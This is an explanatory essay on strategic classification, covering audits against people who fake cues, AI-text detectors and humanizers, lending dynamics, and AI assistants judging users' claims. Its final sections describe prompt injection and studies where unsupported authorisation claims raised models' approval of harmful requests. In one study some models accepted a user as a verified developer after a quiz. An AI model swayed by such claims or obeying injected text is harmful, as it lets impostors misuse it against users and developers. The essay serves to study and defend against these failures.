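Auditing one cue can push people towards faking another. If the lender caught 40% of false asset figures but only 5% of false incomes, the applicant would overstate income at an expected cost of 0.4. To deter someone, the designer has to audit every cue that person would gain from faking. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that with many cues and a fixed limit on inspections, finding the best combination of inspections can be computationally intractable. The deterrence problem becomes tractable if the designer can instead pay for as many inspections as are worthwhile.

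Their condition assumes that an audit is as likely to catch a small lie as a big one. If big lies are easier to catch, people may tell small ones across several cues instead, so an auditor should check each claim and also how a person's claims fit together.

### Keeping a cue that people can fake

Without audits, a designer has to give an easily faked cue less weight or drop it, even if it is very informative about people who don't fake. Audits can make the cue usable again.

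In the pass mark example, passing was worth 30, and no mark could separate genuine applicants from unqualified ones once software had cut the price of a point to 0.2. Suppose the designer restores the original mark of 60 and adds audits, and a caught faker loses the pass and pays a penalty of 10, so *Δ* is 40. People just below the mark can reach it for almost nothing, so *R* is about 30, and a detection rate of 75% deters everybody. If the audits make no mistakes, the score sorts all 1,000 people correctly, and genuine applicants no longer have to pay to raise their scores.

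Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that the gain from audits cannot exceed the value of the information in the fakeable cues, so a weak cue isn't worth an expensive check. Audits help most when a cue is informative, easy to fake and limited in range, as exam grades are, because raising the required mark won't separate people.

### When more auditing does harm

Real audits sometimes accuse honest people. Suppose every unqualified person in the running example can fake the cue for 1. *R* is then 9 and *Δ* is 15, so the service has to catch 60% of mimics to deter them. Suppose also that its audits flag genuine people at one-twentieth the rate they catch mimics.

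| Chance of catching a mimic | Unqualified who pass | Genuine people rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 30% | 700 | 135 | 91.7% |
| 59% | 410 | 266 | 93.2% |
| 60% | 0 | 270 | 97.3% |
| 100% | 0 | 450 | 95.5% |

Accuracy jumps when the audit rate reaches 60%, the point at which faking stops being worthwhile. Beyond that, nobody is left to deter, so more audits can only harm genuine people. If false accusations were four times as common, the service would reject 1,080 genuine people at a 60% audit rate and would do better not to audit at all.

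The peak is sharp because everyone in the example has the same faking cost. If costs vary, accuracy changes more gradually, and it may be best to stop before deterring everyone. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show this for people who differ in how much they lose when caught. If everyone is audited at the same rate, raising it deters those with the most to lose first, and deterring the rest may cost more than it saves. An audit policy that leaves some fakery therefore hasn't necessarily failed.

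False accusations can also drive genuine people away. With a penalty of 200, a caught person would lose 210 in all. If catching every mimic meant wrongly flagging 5% of professionals, a professional applying for something worth 10 would face an expected loss of 10.5.

### Harsh penalties or frequent checks

Deterrence depends on the product of *a* and *Δ*, so a designer can check less often by making penalties harsher. Das and colleagues give two real examples. A driver who evades a toll in Virginia owes the toll plus a fee of up to $100. With a $10 toll and the maximum fee, catching one evader in eleven removes the gain from evading. China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times the value of the illegal sales, so if that value were all profit, a detection rate of 10% to 20% would be enough. In Das and colleagues' model, increasing the penalty never makes things worse, but the model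 assumes that audits never accuse an honest person.

When audits make mistakes, the two ways of deterring people affect the innocent differently. The table gives three policies for the service that deter mimics equally well, since *aΔ* is 9 in each.

| Total loss when caught | Detection rate needed | Genuine people flagged | Their combined loss | Harm if it grows with the square of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
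| 15 | 60% | 270 | 4,050 | 1 |
| 30 | 30% | 135 | 4,050 | 2 |
| 90 | 10% | 45 | 4,050 | 6 |

A firm that doesn't bear the harm to people it wrongly accuses will prefer the last policy, which needs the fewest checks and turns away the fewest customers. A planner who counts that harm may prefer milder penalties and more checks. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti derive this disagreement by assuming that harm grows faster than the penalty. If harm were proportional to the penalty, the innocent would lose 4,050 under every policy, and the planner would also choose the harshest penalty. Their assumption is less clearly right for modest fines, but it seems right for penalties that can end a career, since ten people can often bear a small loss more easily than one person can bear a loss ten times as big.

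In the model, the planner's best penalty doesn't depend on how much people gain by faking. When faking becomes easier, the planner should therefore check more and keep the penalty the same. If the penalty is fixed and the firm chooses only how much to audit, it may audit more than is best for welfare. In one simulation, the firm did best at an audit intensity of about 80%, while welfare peaked at about 75%.

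### Mimics with nothing to lose

All of these calculations assume that the penalty can be imposed on the mimic. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* explicitly requires fines to be collectible for its result to hold, and Das and colleagues assume that the penalty at least cancels the gain. A mimic who is abroad or uses an anonymous account may lose only the chance to pass. In the service's case, *Δ* then falls from 15 to 10. If faking costs 1, *R* is still 9, so the service would have to catch 90% of these mimics to deter them. Its checks catch only 80%, so even checking everyone wouldn't be enough.

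Mimics can also try again. If each attempt costs 1 and has a 20% chance of success, a persistent mimic will need five attempts on average, spending 5 to gain something worth 10. A US court could imprison Christina Chapman for hosting laptops in Arizona, but would find it much harder to punish the North Korean workers who used them. Harsh penalties may therefore deter casual cheats but not professional fraudsters, who are often more dangerous.

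Curl's experience shows how penalties can fail. Brockmeier reports that Stenberg first asked people to declare whether they had used AI, and after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He tried banning offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Publicly shaming them helped a little. In January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards of up to $10,000 for reports, but early data suggested that this might not make much difference either. Some senders may not have been mimics, because many people sincerely believe that a flaw must be real if ChatGPT reports it. A penalty for lying is unlikely to deter people who think they are telling the truth.

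A deposit avoids having to collect a fine, because the sender pays before the check. A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 for each report and paying back $20 if the flaw was real. At those prices, a sender breaks even only if half of their reports are right, and even before AI only one in six was. Paying back $60 would let a sender who is right one time in six break even, while one who is right one time in 25 would lose $7.60 a report on average. But a sender who can't spare $10 may still not report a real flaw.

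## Testing the classifier before use and watching it afterwards

Pass marks, weights and audit rates depend on estimates of how much money or effort it takes to fake the cues and how people will respond to the rule. Past data can't supply these estimates because most of the data come from a time when passing brought no benefit and few people were imitating the cues. A designer therefore has to test the classifier against people who are trying to beat it. The following order of tests works well.

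1. Write down the hidden property and the harm that each kind of error does.
2. Set the highest acceptable rate of false rejections, for each group of genuine people as well as overall, and choose a pass mark that meets it.
3. Measure both kinds of error on past data. The result describes a world without mimics.
4. Make ordinary changes to genuine people's inputs, such as running their text through a grammar checker, and measure false rejections again.
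5. Pay unqualified people to pass, with a stated budget. Let some of them see the rule and keep it from the others. Let programs try too.
6. Report what passing cost next to the error rates, and add it to the list of faking costs.

### Paying people to pass

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, ran a test of this kind with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built an app that recorded how people used their phones, as some lenders do to score borrowers. They first paid participants to change particular habits, which showed how hard each was to change. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and the average length of calls was easier to change than how much the length varied.

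They then offered people up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. When participants learned how the rule worked, standard rules lost 23% of their predictive performance on average. Rules that accounted for the measured costs lost about 8%.

A budget is necessary because someone with enough money can pass almost any classifier. The hypothetical report below assumes that passing is worth 100 and that 50 unqualified testers try at each of two budgets.

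| Condition | Genuine people rejected | Unqualified people who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Past data, nobody trying | 1% | 2% |
| Testers with a budget of 20 | 1% | 8% |
| Testers with a budget of 100 | 1% | 38% |

The report should also give the least that any tester spent to pass. If one tester passed after spending 12, faking is already profitable, and the 8% pass rate will probably rise as others learn the method. If none of the 50 testers had passed, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. The reward for passing should also be similar to what a real mimic would gain, or testers will give up too early.

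### Detectors of AI-written text

AI-text detectors show why the false-rejection rate should come first. Here a false rejection means accusing a human writer of using AI, and a false acceptance means missing AI text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one, RoBERTa, on 1,992 human passages and matching passages from each of four AI models. The passages came from six genres, including news, novels and restaurant reviews. The study also ran the AI passages through a "humanizer", a commercial program that rewrites AI text to evade detection.

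| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed | Missed after rewriting | Missed if at most 0.5% of human passages may be flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0–5% | 0.1–0.4% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 2–21% | 0.8–23% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 26–77% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 31–78% | 0.5–51% | 15–95% | over 99% |

The ranges cover different genres and AI models. The last column uses what Jabarian and Imas call a *policy cap*. The designer sets a maximum rate for one type of error, adjusts each detector to stay within it, and compares their rates of the other type. GPTZero gave its highest scores to about 0.7% of the human passages, so it could meet a cap of 0.5% only by flagging nothing. With a cap of 1%, it missed at most 3% of AI passages.

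These figures probably understate the errors somewhat, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the errors. They expected the results to go out of date and recommended routine public audits.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions of three AI-text detectors available in June 2026 on 495 human passages. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19. All three caught nearly everything that AI models wrote from a short prompt. When the models imitated an author's style after seeing five passages, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the imitations, and 24% to 29% of those in scientific writing.

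A detector that makes no errors on 495 passages could still have a true error rate as high as 0.6%, so that result can't show that it meets a cap of 0.5%. Showing that would take about 600 independent passages without an error. Epoch AI's 495 passages came from only 99 authors, so they amount to fewer than 495 independent tests.

Detectors do much worse on rewritten text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues had a model rewrite 642 published abstracts and then ran the output through a humanizer. Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96% of the humanized abstracts. Jabarian and Imas had found that Pangram missed at most 5% of rewritten passages, but they used a different humanizer, different texts and an earlier version of the detector. A detector's success against one rewriting tool is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed against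 another.

*Humanized but Still True?* (2026) tested five detectors, not including these commercial ones, on AI-styled rewrites of federal texts. Only one reached an AUROC above 0.8. The paper also describes monthly leaderboards that compare 11 to 14 humanizers, so customers can easily see which works best. Even the best one may make a text less accurate, because a rewrite can change a number or drop a name while keeping the general meaning.

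### Who gets the false accusations

Karr and colleagues also tested abstracts that authors had written themselves and the model had only polished. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero 38% to 49%. Someone who has AI polish their own prose is therefore far more likely to be accused than someone who has it write everything and then uses a humanizer.

Whether those flags are mistakes depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. The model had instructions to improve the prose, which goes beyond correcting grammar, and some universities forbid that. But a university that wants to know who did the thinking is relying on a cue for who chose the words. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts and revision histories and asking authors to explain their work.

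Flag rates also differed by subject. Pangram flagged 27% of unaltered theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and 2% of those in chemistry. Some of the writers may have used AI, so the gap doesn't measure false accusations exactly. However, both detectors gave higher scores to text with more long and academic words, which suggests that the ordinary style of some subjects makes their abstracts more likely to be flagged.

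A cap on the overall false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 90% of writers belong to one group, and a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of them and 5.5% of the remaining writers. The overall rate is 1%, but writers in the smaller group are eleven times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

Most tests of evasion alter only the AI text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) applied the same alterations to human text, which grammar checkers and formatting software also change. Some detectors that had seemed to improve were giving higher scores to both human and AI text. At thresholds that flagged 1% of clean human text, the worst combinations of detector and alteration flagged nearly all the altered human text. Cleaning up stray formatting before scoring fixed much of this. Some detectors were also unreliable on short texts. At a threshold meant to flag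 1% of human text, one flagged 61% of human passages cut to 50 words.

### Finding out about the people you rejected

A classifier's owner, like a taxi driver who turns down a passenger, never finds out how the rejected people would have behaved, so false rejections don't show up in the records. Retraining on those records can entrench these mistakes, because a group that the classifier wrongly rejects never gets to show the good behavior that would correct them.

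The remedy is to admit a small random share of the people who fail. In the running example, 1,800 of the 10,000 applicants lack the cue. Suppose the service admits a random 5% of them, or 90 people, and 45 turn out to be real professionals. It can then estimate that about 900 of the 1,800 are real professionals, give or take 190.

Admitting the random sample gives 45 unqualified people access to the tool. If even one of them could do serious harm, the service should investigate the people in the sample instead of admitting them, or give them only limited access. The service would also learn little from admitting them if unqualified people can behave well for months before they do any damage.

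The service also needs to investigate a random sample of the people who pass. If it investigates only those who look suspicious, it will never learn how many mimics look normal.

### Signs of gaming

The clearest warning is a cue becoming more common but less predictive. The number of people who show the cue could rise because of copying or an influx of real professionals, and the service can tell which by checking a random sample of them. In the running example, if the service checked 200 people who show the cue, it would expect to find about two unqualified people before the copying and 20 afterwards.

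Scores may also bunch just above the pass mark. In the example with a mark of 60, each point on the scale starts with about ten people. After 150 people raise their scores to exactly 60, that point has about 160, and there is a gap below it. The bunching shows that people know the mark and are working to reach it, but they may still be qualified. With a mark of 75, everyone who bunches there is genuine. The service should therefore check some of the people just above the mark before raising it further.

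Near-identical applications can mean that one person has many accounts or that many people have bought the same template. Honest people use templates too, and a language model can word each fake application differently. Shared payment details, devices or employment histories are better evidence than shared phrases.

### When the chase settles and when it cycles

Designers usually respond to gaming by retraining the classifier on recent cases. Retraining reduces the weight of a cue that no longer predicts well, which gives mimics a reason to imitate a different cue. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, a designer who kept the rule secret and retrained periodically could do badly for a long time, and sometimes the process never settled.

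*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models many lenders and borrowers who gradually copy whichever strategy pays best. Lenders can be moderate or strict. Good borrowers, who would repay, can apply as they are or pay to improve their application. Bad borrowers can fake a better application cheaply or pay more to become creditworthy.

| Conditions | Where the model ends up |
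|---|---|
| Moderate lenders can't detect fakes | Lenders become strict, good borrowers pay to pass, and bad ones fake and fail |
| The same, but most borrowers are good | Either the outcome above, or lenders stay moderate and fakers pass |
| Moderate lenders detect all fakes | Nearly always, lenders stay moderate, good borrowers pay nothing and bad ones improve |
| Strict lenders detect fakes and tell people how to qualify | Either a steady mix of lenders in which everyone improves, or an endless cycle |

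In the main example, a lender gains 10 from a good loan and loses 50 on a bad one. Lending to everybody therefore breaks even when 50/60, or 83%, of the loans are good, so "most" here means more than 83%.

The cycle in the last row can occur when good borrowers are scarcer than that and most lenders start out moderate. When almost all lenders are moderate, faking spreads because it is the cheapest way to get a loan. Losses from fakers then make strictness more profitable, so more lenders become strict and bad borrowers go back to improving. But strict lenders lose good customers who won't pay to improve their applications, so lenders become moderate again and faking returns. With half of borrowers good, the cycle revolves around a point where 92% of lenders are moderate and 20% of bad borrowers fake. A fall in faking may therefore be only one phase of the cycle.

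Faster retraining can leave lenders worse off. In one setting, when lenders adapted five times as fast as borrowers instead of at the same speed, the share of starting points that led to moderate lenders and successful fakers rose from 30% to 52%. Fast lenders relax before all good borrowers have begun paying to improve their applications. The good borrowers who haven't started then have no reason to, and a lender that became strict again would lose them. Couto and colleagues note that earlier work on a single decision-maker found that faster updating reduced risk, so this result may depend on competition between lenders.

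### Learning by accepting everyone

A designer who updates a classifier in response to mimics usually sees only their altered features. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) describes a way around this. For each new person, the designer randomly chooses either a rule that is still consistent with past evidence or a rule that accepts everyone, and announces the choice. A person who knows that everyone will be accepted has no reason to fake, so the designer sees their real features and can then discard every rule that would have misclassified them.

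Suppose one of a million candidate rules is perfect and 10,000 people apply. The method would accept about 4% of them unconditionally, and its expected number of mistakes would be at most several hundred. Even when no rule is perfect, the extra mistakes per person made by a more elaborate version, compared with the best fixed rule, shrink towards zero.

The guarantee requires the designer to know which changes people can make and to learn the truth about each person afterwards. New software can let people make changes the designer doesn't know about, and the designer usually can't learn the truth about people who were rejected. Announcing a day of open admission would attract mimics who would otherwise stay away, so the service should wait until each person applies and then decide at random whether to grant them open admission.

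### How much to keep secret

Hutton and colleagues' designer reveals the rule before people respond. If people know only the odds, the designer may keep making extra mistakes at a steady rate. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, found a similar problem when people don't know the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the designer's mistakes, by about ten if each rule counts 90% as much as the next newer one. People who couldn't pass a known rule would leave their features alone, but they may change them when the rule is hidden, so the designer can't tell what their original features were.

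These are worst cases, and secrecy can help in practice. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of Colombia, where local officials learned the eligibility rule for a welfare programme. The resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget. In their own experiment, though, disclosure did much less damage to a rule built to withstand gaming. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* calls the extra error from hiding a rule the "price of opacity", and gives a condition under which it is positive, making openness the better policy.

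Secrecy also makes it harder for honest people to supply the right evidence, correct a mistake or appeal. A reasonable compromise is to publish what people must show and how often audits happen, but not whom the next audit will select or which small stylistic habits a detector looks for. Comparing the paid testers who saw the rule with those who didn't shows how much protection secrecy gives. If most of the informed testers pass easily, the classifier will work only until the rule leaks.

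### A detector for deceptive job advertisements

*Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* (Siraj, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used signalling theory to design a classifier for job advertisements that lead to forced labour. Anti-slavery charities supplied 164 advertisements that had led to confirmed cases, and the researchers added 300 from employers whom the charities' experts had vetted. The best model had an AUROC of 0.99 on the 93 advertisements held back for testing. It correctly flagged 28 of the 33 deceptive advertisements and wrongly flagged one of the 60 legitimate ones.

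The use of confirmed outcomes is a strength, since many studies of deception rely on someone's opinion of what looks suspicious. The weak point is the estimate of how hard the cues are to fake. The most influential cue was a readability score that rises with longer words, and Siraj and colleagues call vocabulary "costly to fake". Any recruiter with a chatbot can now improve an advertisement's vocabulary in seconds. The deceptive advertisements date from April 2022 to April 2024, so many of them predate the widespread use of chatbots. The researchers acknowledge this threat but did not test it. They could have had a language model rewrite the 33 deceptive advertisements in the test set and scored them again, at almost no cost.

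Mentions of visas or sponsorship are harder for exploiters to remove, because the advertisement has to attract people who need a visa. They appeared in 49% of deceptive advertisements and 4% of legitimate ones. But Siraj and colleagues attribute the gap partly to legitimate employers with domestic jobs, who rarely mention visas. The cue may be much less informative among employers who recruit abroad, which is where the tool would be most useful.

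Using vetted employers also makes the task look easier than it is. Small honest businesses may use simple words and poor photographs too, and the researchers warn that the system could flag them. They recommend further checks instead of automatic rejection, which is particularly important when deception is rare. If one advertisement in 1,000 were deceptive and the error rates stayed the same, the model would flag about 20 honest advertisements for every deceptive one. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on one mistake in 60.

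A better design would add evidence that a chatbot can't fabricate, such as a recruiter's licence confirmed with the regulator or a call to the employer's published number. It would also report false rejections separately for small employers and for employers that sponsor visas.

### When to drop a cue

A designer should drop a cue at once if random checks show that it no longer improves decisions beyond what the other cues achieve, because genuine people must still make an effort to provide it. The comparison has to hold the other cues constant and include enough cases that one bad month could not explain the result.

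If paid testers can fake a cue for less than an adversary gains by passing, but few real adversaries have started faking it, the cue may still be useful for a while. The designer should reduce its weight, add audits if they are affordable, and have a replacement ready. The designer should also drop a cue if it pushes false rejections above the cap for any group and the designer can't offer that group another way to qualify.

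Dropping one cue changes how hard the others are to fake. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of American colleges that stopped requiring admissions tests during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. The designer should repeat the paid test on the remaining cues soon after dropping one.

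Once faking the old cue brings no benefit, mimics stop doing it, and the cue may seem to recover because it predicts well again in the records. Restoring it for that reason would lead mimics to fake it again, so the designer should restore it only if faking it has become harder or an audit can now catch it.

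## AI assistants judging users, instructions and other AIs

An exploitative recruiter has to mention visas to reach people who need them, but someone writing to an AI assistant can include or leave out whatever they like. The assistant usually sees only text, and from it has to infer what the user wants, whether an instruction came from the user or from a web page, and whether another AI's claim is true.

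### What a stated purpose is worth

Suppose someone asks how much of a common heart medicine would kill an adult. A nurse might ask because a patient has swallowed too many tablets, and a poisoner could send the same words. Adding "I'm a nurse" takes either of them a few seconds. In the separating condition, *G* and *U* are both close to zero, so anyone who wants the answer will add the sentence once they learn it helps.

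An assistant has to choose one response for everyone who sends the same message, whether they are a nurse or a poisoner. Suppose one sender in 10,000 means harm, an answer gives each of the others a benefit of 1, and it lets the poisoner do *L* more damage than they could with information anyone can look up. Answering is then worthwhile if *L* is below 9,999. If nurses and poisoners are equally likely to say they are nurses, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the threshold stays at 9,999. The decision depends on how bad the harm could be and how much the answer adds to publicly available information. An assistant can therefore sensibly answer most questions about medicines without asking for a reason, and refuse some questions about viruses whatever reason the user gives.

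Models often give unsupported claims too much weight. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) asked nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to approve or refuse requests. Adding an unsupported report that someone had authorised the request raised the average approval rate from 16% to 30% for 754 harmful prompts, and from 53% to 74% for 250 unsafe actions by AI agents. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the leading assistants may be harder to sway.

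A stated purpose still has some uses. It helps the assistant choose what to include, since a nurse and a frightened parent need different advice about the same overdose. It can also be evidence of bad intent. Few people gain anything by saying they want to hurt someone, so such a statement is better evidence than a claim to be a nurse, unless the person is joking or writing fiction. But mostly careless people reveal their intent this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of the company's Claude models, describes open malice as often a sign that someone is not very sophisticated. More capable users present their work as research that could serve good or bad ends.

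People can also be sincere but mistaken about the purpose of their work. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them what the programme was for. They would have honestly stated a peaceful purpose, so even a perfect lie detector would not have flagged them.

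A user's whole history gives the assistant's owner more evidence than one message does. However, the same report describes weapons developers who spread their work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the full aim. An account may also have more than one user. One account that drafted a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox belonged to a reseller, who served more than a dozen unrelated customers through it.

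### Verification by quiz

Belfast taxi drivers tested passengers they doubted by asking about local streets, and an assistant could try something similar. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five assistants that the user had helped to develop them. All five replied that they couldn't verify this. The researchers then asked each assistant to write its own questions to distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user, and to judge the answers.

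Claude refused because it had nothing to check the answers against. ChatGPT set a quiz but said that good answers would show knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama each set a quiz, graded it and accepted the user as a developer, and Qwen welcomed the user back to the team. The user's answers combined public documentation with detailed engineering explanations, but the user never supplied a staff record, a company login or a signature.

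The procedure is circular because the same system produced the questions, the standard for a good answer and the verdict, and nothing from outside the conversation supported the claim. A quiz can identify someone only if the examiner already has the right answers and outsiders can't easily get them. The taxi drivers could check answers because they knew the streets. Mistral's questions were about undisclosed data and internal performance measures, but it had no record of either. It could judge only whether an answer sounded like a developer's, and any good language model can write one that does.

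Harder questions would not help, and might favour impostors, who can invent details that a real developer may refuse to reveal because they are confidential. If 80% of real developers and 95% of impostors with a chatbot gave impressive answers, passing the quiz would have a likelihood ratio of 0.84 and would count slightly against the person.

When Abbas and Xu asked Qwen and Mistral whether the "verified" label gave the user any new access, both said it changed nothing. Trying to use a restricted function would have given stronger evidence, because a model can be wrong about its own situation. Llama, for example, claimed after accepting the user that it could see details of its hardware and settings, some of which conflicted with the computer the researchers were using. It still refused requests for server names, keys and other secrets. The study gives one outcome for each assistant, so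 it shows that false verification can happen but not how often.

A wrong verdict in a chat about who a user is may do no harm if separate software controls access. The danger is that an agent, an AI system that takes actions as well as answering, will save "role: developer, status: verified" in its memory, and a later step could then treat the note as fact. Abbas and Xu did not observe this, but they recommend that only an outside login system be able to create or change identity records. Without such a system, they argue, the right verdict is "cannot verify".

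### What the verified-access programmes check

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to ask for outside evidence before they relax their restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. In both fields, good and bad uses can look the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists had to isolate the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash.

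OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added levels for people willing to give more proof that they defend computer systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Individuals must show government identification. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since 1 September they have also needed a passkey stored in a physical device, and that those without one return to ordinary access. The programme supports tasks such as analysing malicious software and checking that fixes to flawed software work, according to SecurityBrief.

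Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. For biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the conditions for using its main models, and a separate process covers GPT-Rosalind, its most capable life sciences model. Anthropic has also introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals a version of its models with looser biology restrictions.

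| Programme | Who can apply | What applicants must show | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Photo identification or business registration, a description of their security work, secure logins | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming that suspected flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Also evidence of professional testing work, and stricter security, including background checks | Authorised attempts to break into systems, and writing the tools for them |
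| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 people | Also authority to test critical systems, in a review that involves the US government | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Individuals and organisations | For individuals, government identification and a hardware passkey | More capable models for defensive work |
| OpenAI, biology | Organisations only | Identity, affiliation, a research purpose that fits the institution, controls against misuse by staff | Approved uses such as vaccine development and public-health work |

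Faking the evidence for these requirements is much harder than typing a false claim in a chat. Anthropic asks for evidence that it can check at the source, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It also checks that the name on the evidence matches the applicant. These checks bring the difficulty of passing fraudulently closer to that of deceiving a registry or a certification body.

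Organisations still only have to attest to some requirements, such as running background checks and securing their devices. An attestation takes almost no effort to fake, so its value depends on the penalty for lying. OpenAI treats false information as a breach of contract and can end access, which is a threat to an established laboratory but not to a front company that expects to disappear.

When applicants can choose which proof to offer, the easiest proof to obtain also matters more than the average one. A security firm applying for Red Team Access can offer any one of several proofs, including recent public credit for finding a software flaw. That credit is probably becoming easier to earn, since AI can now help people find flaws. Meeting the requirements does not guarantee approval, and a reviewer may notice that a firm has little else to show. Even so, Anthropic should re-estimate how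 hard each proof is to obtain whenever AI models, including its own, improve.

The security conditions protect access after approval. Anthropic describes attackers who stole a company's key for an AI service (a code that programs use to log in) and used it for about three weeks. The programme now requires keys to expire within seven days, which would have limited the attackers to a week at most. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will no longer allow such keys.

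### Who is left out, and what verification misses

In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* covered only select institutions with service agreements, so a biologist without an institution could not qualify, however good their reasons. OpenAI acknowledged that its ordinary safeguards caused a lot of friction for some researchers. Individuals also can't apply for Anthropic's two higher tiers. People on Claude's free plan can't join Anthropic's cyber programme, and individuals need the physical identity document, not a photocopy.

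Organisations that are who they claim to be may also be refused access. Under the October text of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. Identifying itself accurately may therefore make such an applicant less likely to be approved. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI is also tightening its limits on high-risk organisations and countries.

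The harm from a false rejection depends on what the rejected person gets instead. When the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5 block a request, a less capable model answers it. A student then gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, while someone planning a weapon loses the most dangerous help. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology blocked, and in August 2026 it reported that a more precise filter had reduced switches to the less capable model by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and the design of molecules remained restricted. The announcement gives no matching figure for harmful requests that get through, so it doesn't show whether the filter became less effective at blocking them.

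Anthropic's investigations led it to favour verifying users for the most advanced biology. In two cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, and the work went ahead largely unhindered because it could have led to either medicines or poisons. Anthropic did not claim that these scientists meant harm. It concluded that filters can't reliably detect intent in such technical fields, and that the only safe way to provide these capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

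However, the same cases show why verification is not enough. Many of the people involved were working scientists with genuine institutional ties, and in one case a link to a military research institute was part of what worried the investigators. No credential, including a licence or a job, can establish what someone will do next. One extortionist in the report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that they had also broken into. If that is true, this person had a real record of helpful security work while also committing crimes.

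The companies therefore keep monitoring users after admitting them. Anthropic normally requires members to let it store their data so it can look for misuse, and it forbids some activities in every tier, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data. OpenAI requires biology customers to name a person responsible for insider threats and to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. After Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave researchers in unsupported regions covert access to its models, the operator returned within days and later used subscriptions under new identities. Verification makes bans more effective because getting another person's passport and face takes much longer than the minute needed to get another email address.

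Neither company states on its programme page how many impostors it has admitted or how many honest applicants it has refused, so outsiders can judge the requirements but not yet the results.

### Labels that say who is speaking

An assistant can correctly identify its user and still obey someone else. A language model receives one continuous stream of text containing its developer's instructions, the user's messages, its own earlier reasoning and any web pages or files it has opened. Software around the model inserts *role labels*, markers that show where each part came from. Models learn in training to rank the developer's instructions above the user's and to treat text from a web page as information, never as commands.

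*Prompt injection* is an attack that gets a model to treat text from a less trusted source as if it came from a more trusted one. For example, someone might put an instruction on a web page, hoping that an agent asked to summarise the page will follow it. The role label should prevent this, because the software adds it afterwards and whoever wrote the page can't control it. The label is therefore an index of where the text came from, unlike the text's style, which anyone can imitate.

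Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined which of the two a model relies on. They used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its output. They trained the probes on ordinary web passages, placing each passage under five labels in turn: the developer's instructions, the user's message, the model's reasoning, the model's answer, and output from a tool such as a web browser. Because the wording was the same under every label, the probes could learn only how the label affected the model's internal state.

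They then applied the probes in the model gpt-oss-20b to a short conversation about gardening, changing only the labels. The table shows how strongly the probe classed the reasoning passages as the model's own reasoning.

| Labels on the conversation | Average probability of "the model's own reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 85% |
| No labels | 83% |
| Everything labelled as the user's words | 85% |

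The probe classified passages that sounded like reasoning as reasoning even when they were labeled as the user's, giving them only a 2% probability of being the user's words. With the correct labels, it classified the user's actual text as reasoning only 3% of the time, so it wasn't classifying everything as reasoning.

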